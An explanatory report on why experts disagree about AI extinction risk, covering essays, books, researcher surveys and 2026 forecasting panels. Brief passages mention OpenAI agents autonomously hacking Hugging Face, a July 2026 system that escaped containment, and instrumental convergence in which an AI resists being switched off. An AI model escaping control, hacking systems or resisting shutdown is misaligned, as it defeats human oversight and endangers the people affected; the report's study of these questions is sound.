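In a July 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. The second is to calculate from well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path. The third, when neither is possible, is to ask people for their judgement. They argued that every estimate of extinction risk from AI rests on judgement, because AI has never wiped out a species like ours and no tested theory predicts whether it will.

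They also denied that a good forecasting record could make such judgements reliable, because a record is very weak evidence of how well someone estimates tiny probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and none of them happens. The probability of that result is 37% if the forecaster was right (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 90% if the true chance of each disaster was 0.1%. A clean record therefore barely helps to distinguish an accurate forecaster from one whose estimates are ten times too high.

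Narayanan and Kapoor ended the essay by arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the restrictions are expensive.

But a government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. If it does nothing, it acts as though the risk were small enough to ignore. Growiec and Prettner argue that the exact number matters less than it seems. They calculated that a planner acting for all of humanity should pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction under a wide range of assumptions, including low probabilities. If the risk could not be reduced to zero, the planner might even prefer not to build the technology. The result was especially sensitive to whether human well-being can grow without limit. If it can, the possible gains from AI can outweigh the chance of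 extinction, although the planner would still pay a lot for safety.

Both sides can be partly right. Safety research costs little compared with the possible loss, so it makes sense even if the probability of extinction is quite uncertain. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would cost far more, and a government would need better evidence than a survey median to justify one. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Ng opposes relying on an average of people's opinions, but he wants government agencies to estimate the probability of each step in a disaster.

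Surveys have no good way to record this sort of dissent. Someone who thinks the question has no answer can either invent a number or refuse to take part, as Dietterich did with AI Impacts' survey. The published median doesn't show the objection in either case.

### Attention and motives

Timnit Gebru, who founded a research institute on the social effects of AI, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, published a response to the pause letter within days, in March 2023. They wrote it with Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, their co-authors on an influential 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. The four argued that AI is already causing harm and that identifiable companies are responsible, because they exploit workers, take people's data, flood the world with synthetic text and images, and concentrate power in a few hands. They also argued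 that talk of powerful digital minds makes the machine look responsible instead of the people who built and sold it. Bender developed the case in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

Others have since applied the argument to later rounds of alarm. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one such round a year since the pause letter, and argues that the vocabulary of superintelligence misdirects public concern and makes good law harder to write. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects even Narayanan and Kapoor's calmer label, "normal technology". Ng told the Senate forum that politicians have limited time for AI, and that alarm about extinction leaves less of it for products that are already risky.

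*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential threats made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which already concerned them more. The experiments measured opinions shortly after participants read a text, so they can't show how parliaments divide their time or foundations their money. Constantin supports the same conclusion with a paragraph of the European Union's AI Act that lists disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons alongside AI that people can't control.

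Gebru and Bender reject the idea of an approaching superintelligence, but their complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms does not depend on extinction being unlikely. Someone who put the risk at 5% could share their priorities if present harms were easier to reduce.

Many critics add that the warnings serve the people who make them. Ng thinks large companies encourage fear to win regulations their smaller competitors can't afford, and that nonprofits use it to raise money. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) and *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) treat extinction as a story the industry promotes. Marcus (2026) says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that investors give AI companies billions more whenever somebody predicts the end of the world.

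The critics disagree about whether extinction warnings are good marketing for AI companies. In 2023, Mitchell said it was "great marketing" to call an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. LeCun told Forlini that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the pause letter, accepts that at least some of the companies' staff believe what they say. Financial motives are a poor explanation for Hinton's warnings, because he gave up his job at Google before he spoke. A profitable warning needs careful checking, but it could still be true.

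### Mitchell: what do these systems understand?

Melanie Mitchell mainly argues that people are bad at judging machines that talk, because it is hard not to treat a fluent speaker as someone with thoughts and aims. But people learn about the world by acting on it from infancy, and much of what they learn never gets written down. A language model trained on text lacks that experience.

Mitchell gave Griffiths an example of how this misleads people. The press had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied about why it needed help. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web. A person typed in every prompt, suggested the hiring service and carried out each step. She thought the only plausible route to extinction was a human deliberately misusing AI, and she didn't believe that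 would happen either, because many layers of institutions and technology protect society from shocks.

Many researchers share her uncertainty about understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), by Mitchell and her colleague David Krakauer, cites a 2022 survey that asked 480 language technology researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They split 51% to 49%.

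Stuart Russell debated Mitchell on a similar motion in 2021, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). His work suggests that the best reply to her is that a machine can do harm without understanding or wanting anything in the human sense, as long as it is good at achieving an objective that its makers specified badly. A chess program beats people whether or not it understands chess. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, no person typed in the steps, and people could see the damage without settling what the agents understood.

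Mitchell still holds that AI does not think or reason as people do, and she discussed better ways to measure machine cognition in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026). If current tests are as misleading as she believes, both high scores and failures are weak evidence about how near dangerous AI is. Her argument therefore supports uncertainty better than it supports her confidence in 2023 that AI was no existential threat.

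### Yudkowsky and Soares: far too mild

Yudkowsky signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 but not the pause letter. He wrote in *Time* that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the full case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They start from the fact that companies train AI systems rather than design them in detail, so developers can't choose exactly what goals a system ends up with. They argue that a system much more capable than people, and with different goals, would use the resources people need to live. Developers would have to succeed on the first attempt that mattered, with no chance to learn from the disaster. Bourgon (2023) had made a similar case to senators in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI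 Insight Forum*, saying that the methods of the past fifty years would not work for future general AI systems.

Marcus praises Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of how everyone dies unconvincing. He argues that even a superintelligence with a motive to kill would have to defeat billions of resourceful people, and he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares know little about how wars work. LeCun would reject an earlier step in their argument, because if AI improves gradually, engineers get many attempts and can use what they learn from each failure in a weak system to improve the next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those lessons to stop applying once a system is clever enough to anticipate its makers. This dispute is hard to resolve in advance because an incident like the one in July 2026 fits both accounts. People survived that failure and could learn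 from it, but the system escaped containment even though they were trying to contain it.

Whether Yudkowsky or Ng is further from the middle of the field depends on whether the distance is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The median AI author gave 5% on AI Impacts' general question in 2023. An estimate of 95% is 90 percentage points above that, while Ng's is 5 points below it. As a ratio, Ng's is further away, because 95% is 19 times the median and the median is 500,000 times Ng's figure.

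### Who has moved, and whose predictions held

Most of the changes of mind happened before or during 2023. Bengio told Griffiths that he had become worried about superhuman AI because recent systems had improved so much just from more computing power and data. LeCun said Hinton had shortened his estimate for human-level AI from 50–100 years to about 20. None of the main dissenters has changed their mind as much since. Several of the dissenters' predictions can now be checked, as can one that Tegmark passed on from people on his own side.

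| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022: a model trained only on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Failed. Language models could answer such questions by 2023 |
| LeCun, June 2023: language models that write one word after another will disappear within five years | Open until June 2028, but they still dominate |
| Mitchell, June 2023: AI will not soon be able to replace people in every part of life | Held so far |
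| Narayanan: automating nearly all the tasks in a job will not cause a sudden break | Held so far in software, by his account |
| Tegmark, June 2023: many people expect superhuman AI within two years | Did not happen by mid-2025 |

LeCun's five-year bet has also gone badly in another way. He expected something new to replace language models because they could not reason or plan. Companies instead trained language models to reason, and he has had to qualify his view because of the results. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports from Seoul that in October 2026 he described current AI as replaying what humans already know, "except" in mathematics and software development. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, which is milder than calling them intrinsically unsafe.

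The dissenters' predictions have generally been more accurate about how quickly AI changes work than about what it can do. Mitchell's prediction, even if correct, is weak evidence that AI is safe, because AI could be dangerous without replacing people everywhere. Tegmark's example shows that those worried about extinction have also expected too much too soon.

When the dissenters have changed their views, it has mostly been about capabilities. LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software, and Narayanan makes one for self-improving AI. But LeCun is still as unworried about extinction as he was in Toronto.

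## Surveys of why researchers differ and what worries them, 2024 to early 2026

LeCun, Ng and Mitchell have explained at length why they don't expect AI to cause extinction, but they may not be typical of their field. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts which of the usual arguments they accepted and how much they knew about safety research. A team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers what worried them most about AI, and few mentioned extinction. Neither survey asked how likely extinction was, so the results can't confirm or refute the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

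### What Field's respondents believed

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% took part. Most of the people on his list had written papers for the NeurIPS conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship during which he ran the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers. The number may be smaller, because that group's average scores are all exact sevenths, as they would be if seven people had answered.

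Field based the survey's nine statements on the most common objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI researchers. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. For eight of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group.

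| Statement | Agreed | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
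| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned (78% in Field's summary) and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone who puts the risk at 2% and often hears other people say 50% could think both that the danger deserves attention and that people exaggerate it.

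Respondents could also decide for themselves what counted as catastrophic, so the 77% are not necessarily worried about extinction. Field asked them to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that people expect it to come from rogue AI, when the real danger is slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another named the belief that AI would eventually destroy humans, and a third named the belief that catastrophe is impossible.

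Field found that respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to think that we can always switch them off and that the risks are overstated. He calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view, in which advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two views also differ on how soon to build AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

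Field's correlations show that certain beliefs cluster together, but they don't show that experts fall into two camps, since beliefs can be correlated even when people's views vary along a continuum. The correlations also don't show whether researchers want AGI soon because they think they could switch it off, or whether wanting AGI leads them to think so.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

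Field suggests that many sceptics may not know the safety literature. His main example is instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bengio's reply to LeCun. AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as survival and influence, because those are useful for almost any goal. A robot that delivers parcels can't deliver them if someone switches it off, so it would have a reason to prevent this even if nobody had given it a desire to survive.

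Only 21% of respondents knew the term "well" or "a fair amount". Field mistakenly writes in his summary that only 21% had *heard* of it. In his results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. By comparison, 47% were familiar with the alignment problem and 8% with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

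However, people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Of the same respondents, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, something most people who train models do routinely. And 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, although most respondents didn't know the name of the theory that predicts this.

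Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. The more striking comparisons depend on very few people. About 26 respondents were familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of them (four people) thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

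Even a solid correlation would not show that ignorance makes people complacent. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and those who worry most may take jobs in safety, where they learn all the terms. An invented group of 100 experts shows how much difference a few such people can make:

| | People | Say risks are overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers, who all know the term | 10 | 0 |
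| Others who know the term | 10 | 5 |
| Others who don't know the term | 80 | 40 |

Five of the 20 people who know the term (25%) say the risks are overstated, compared with 50% of those who don't know it. The correlation is −0.20, close to Field's. But the difference disappears when the ten safety researchers are excluded. Field's sample had a similar proportion of safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety.

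Field also included a small experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked for their opinions again afterwards. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Stuart Russell. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Respondents also read for only five minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of knowing the literature.

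At an hour-long Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

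Prior familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with people's risk estimates before the talk, which suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't explain low concern. Hearing the arguments can evidently make newcomers more worried, at least for an evening and among people who chose to attend a talk on AI extinction risk.

Other studies also suggest that unfamiliarity explains only part of the disagreement. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had barely considered it gave estimates four percentage points apart, a gap far too small to explain why some experts say 0.1% and others 50%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project typically spent 80 hours on the arguments and remained sceptical.

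### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers an open-ended question rather than having them respond to arguments about catastrophe. In June and July 2024, the UCL team emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from the author lists of about 43,000 papers published online since 2020 in four areas of AI. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the number sent out. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Just over three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

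In all, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into about fifty categories, placing each answer in up to three. The table shows some of the categories.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
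| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 people named existential risk, which put it sixteenth on the list. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that opinion within AI research is far more diverse than the public debate suggests, and that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The team wants policymakers to work on harms that already concern people "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

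The 3.4% depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. AI Impacts had asked about extinction and disempowerment together, but the UCL team counted them separately, and also had separate categories for alignment and advanced AI. Together, these four categories would cover 4% of answers if they overlapped completely and 10.4%, about as many as malicious use, if they didn't overlap at all. Not all of these respondents had a catastrophe in mind. One answer under alignment was about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests.

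Some answers classed as malicious use may have been about mass death, for example from a plague that terrorists designed with AI. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, notes that few people who mentioned misuse said what kind they meant. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she answers "our survey suggests not", but accepts that the 3% who named existential risk "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. She also found that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies. Yudkowsky expected insiders to see AGI coming before everyone else. If they did, this had not made company researchers more likely to name extinction in 2024, though most people who work on AI at companies are not at the leading laboratories.

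Beliefs about AGI made more difference. About half of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely to name hype. But those who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

The UCL team's recommendation goes further than its evidence supports. A ranking of people's main worries can't show which risks are worth guarding against. A homeowner may worry most about the mortgage and still have good reason to insure the house against fire. The answers were also 20 months old when the paper came out in March 2026, and AI had progressed rapidly in that time.

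### The dispute over method

Katja Grace of AI Impacts criticised the UCL survey in October 2025, responding to the first results, which the team had published that March in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In AI Impacts' guide to its own methods, she objects that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers, and that the team did not appear to have tried to reduce or measure the bias this might cause. She also thinks the team was unclear about whom it had invited, and points out that it excluded about 20% of completed surveys.

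O'Donovan and colleagues answer two of these points in the 2026 paper. They explain how they built their list, and they kept only surveys from people who had ticked a consent box, which accounts for the missing fifth. Her other objections stand. The team offered no payment, and says only that "we can assume some self-selection bias". A survey about responsibility from a department that studies science and society might well attract people who care about the social effects of AI. But the bias would have to be very large to change the main result. If the people who didn't reply were three times as likely to name existential risk, the share would still be only about one in ten.

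O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue that Grace's survey treats researchers as if they had a special ability to predict the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also mention that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable and that many researchers worry more about other harms, so she and O'Donovan's team disagree more about which question is worth asking researchers than about what researchers think.

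### How 5% and 3% can both be true

Answers in the UCL survey depended heavily on whether they were suggested. Respondents also got a list of possible harms and could tick as many as they liked. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. Only 8.8% of the people who filled in the empty box wrote about misinformation, so most of those who thought it was a problem gave another answer when they had to choose one thing.

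The same can happen with extinction. Suppose 1,000 researchers answer both AI Impacts' question and the UCL team's. The numbers in this example are invented, but they match the real survey results, in which the median was 5%, 47% gave at least 10%, and 3.4% named existential risk.

| Probability of extinction or disempowerment | Researchers | Name it as their main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 420 | 0 |
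| 5% | 110 | 1 |
| 10% to 20% | 290 | 5 |
| 25% to 50% | 130 | 12 |
| Over 50% | 50 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 34 |

The researchers' median probability is 5%, but only 34 of the 1,000 name extinction as their main worry. Someone in the 10% to 20% row may think that extinction, if it comes, is decades away, whereas misinformation is doing damage now. Others may name a problem they come across in their own work, or one they think somebody can do something about.

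The 3.4% therefore neither undermines nor supports the 5%. If 34 of 1,000 researchers gave extinction a 50% chance and the rest gave it none, the median would be zero, but those 34 could still name it as their main worry. An open question shows what is on researchers' minds, but finding out how likely they think extinction is requires asking them directly.

### Choosing the experts

Survey results also depend on which experts are asked. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at about 7%.

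Surveys have also tested agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, although not among experts. In July 2023, 70% of American voters polled agreed with it. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. At Soares's talk at Harvard in 2026, 93% of the 89 people agreed before he spoke. Opinion may have shifted between 2024 and 2026, but it is unlikely to have shifted that far, so much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

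The same problem affects surveys of safety specialists. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The full range was 5% to 95%, so the lowest answer was the same as the median among AI authors in 2023.

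Part of the gap exists because the question covered every cause, not only AI. One attendee's probability came mostly from a scenario in which technology causes civilisation to collapse and nuclear war follows. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. So the 25% is not an estimate of extinction from AI, though people at such a meeting probably had AI mostly in mind.

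Selection probably explains much of the rest. Few people make a career of preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, and the organisers invited people who had made such a career. Similarly, most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, while most philosophers do not. The specialists may have been persuaded by arguments their colleagues never studied, or they may have chosen the subject because they already believed. We can't tell which from a survey of specialists alone.

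Surveying AI authors instead does not avoid selection bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Someone who thought that advanced AI would probably kill everyone might refuse to help build it, and so would never publish at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. Because of these biases, the safety leaders' median is probably higher than that of informed people in general, and the AI authors' median may be lower.

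The safety leaders also differed considerably among themselves. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing explained about 6% of the variation. They agreed more about what to work on next. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average they wanted slightly less work on preventing a takeover by AI itself, perhaps because they thought it already received a large share. As in the UCL survey, the issues people most wanted others to pay attention to did not reliably indicate how likely they thought a disaster was.

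Broader polls of researchers mostly avoid asking for a probability of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This fits with Field's finding that only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, but it concerns how near AGI is, not how dangerous it would be. AI Impacts has published results from the 2024 edition of its survey. It sums up researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

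Bao and colleagues came closer than Field to testing whether researchers divide into camps, because they used a statistical method that groups people, whereas Field had grouped beliefs. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, at 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Another 29% had no clear view either way, 21% were positive and just under 10% were sceptical.

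## 2026: panel forecasts and public warnings from AI company staff

Most of the surveys so far questioned their respondents once. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, began asking the same people new questions every month to learn how their views change and whose forecasts turn out to be right. It plans to run this Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) until 2028.

The panel started with 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Only 20 experts worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia). The panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was similar, with nine of its 272 AI risk specialists coming from frontier companies.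 Panels like these mostly measure what well-informed outsiders think. Many insiders also spoke publicly in 2026, and those who gave figures gave much higher ones.

### Two per cent or ten per cent

LEAP's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe directly, using the same threshold as in the XPT, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked for forecasts under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

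| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two experts could accept every number in this table, and so agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be, yet give different risks for the century. One who is sure that progress will be slow would give 2%, and one who is sure that it will be rapid would give 10%. Much of the disagreement about risk therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

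The two columns also resemble an older disagreement. In the XPT, the median forecast for AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI specialists. The XPT didn't tell participants to assume any particular speed of AI progress, and they were different people, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. But we would expect it if the superforecasters of 2022 had mostly pictured slow progress and the specialists rapid progress.

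Disagreement about speed can't explain the whole gap, though. After eight weeks of debate in 2023, the institute's concerned participants put existential catastrophe at 20% and its sceptics at 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. Even three fivefold differences multiplied together would give a ratio of only 125. People who differ that much must also disagree about what very capable AI would do, or about how people would respond.

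The experts' written explanations point to that second disagreement. Optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. Yudkowsky predicts nearly the opposite, that people will say "later" after each new warning.

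The panel did expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The public put the chance of such an event at 35%.

The panel's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as such a restriction because both models were already out. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of its next model, GPT-5.6,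 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

### What the ten per cent leaves out

The 10% is the estimated chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, so it includes disasters that fall far short of extinction. In the XPT, specialists thought catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. If LEAP's experts saw a similar ratio, their 10% would correspond to an extinction risk of roughly 2%. This is only a guess, because the institute did not ask them for that figure.

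The threshold also excludes some outcomes that worry people a great deal, such as machines taking permanent control without killing anyone, or a slow decline in population over several decades. AI Impacts' surveys of AI authors include permanent disempowerment, so LEAP's 10% and the AI authors' 5% are answers to different questions and don't show which group is more worried.

The institute also asked about catastrophe from all causes. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15%. The institute then calculated AI's share of each expert's total. The median share was 67%, compared with roughly 30% assuming slow progress. Experts with high shares argued that AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while those with low shares thought the other dangers were large enough on their own.

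*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports expert forecasts of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when neither slow nor rapid progress is assumed. We can use these to estimate how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If progress could only be slow or rapid, a 25% chance of rapid progress would give 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2% for 2050, and about 0.3% for 2030. This is only a rough estimate, because progress could also be moderate and medians need not combine in this way.

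A more direct measure comes from LEAP's first wave, in which the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that rapid progress best matched reality. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after readers objected. An expert could expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" and still think it very unlikely that rapid progress would have happened, just as a person who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

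### How far individuals differed

A median does not show how far apart the individual answers are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the first three waves and found that roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which panellists can express by giving a range as well as a best guess.

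For example, suppose one expert forecasts 20, give or take 10, and another forecasts 40, give or take 10. Their average is 30, so each best guess is 10 away from it, which is also how unsure each expert is of their own forecast. If all the experts had been equally unsure but had given the same best guess, disagreement would have contributed nothing.

On some questions the gap was very wide. When the institute asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI, the top quarter of the experts expected 50% and the bottom quarter 10%. The published medians for catastrophe don't include such a breakdown, but experts probably disagree at least as much about an unprecedented event as about drug sales. In the XPT, the specialists' forecasts for extinction differed by more than a factor of ten.

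The experts differed much more within each profession than between professions. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on every question about how far AI would progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

### Expectations rise, and progress outruns them

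Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the eighth wave of its panel survey, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups.

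About three-quarters of people ended within one point of their initial forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. These increases and decreases partly cancel out in the average.

The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because these dates assume AGI arrives this century, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% × 50%).

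AI progress had begun to outpace these forecasts while the survey was still open. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with 80% reliability. The best model could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

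This was part of a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

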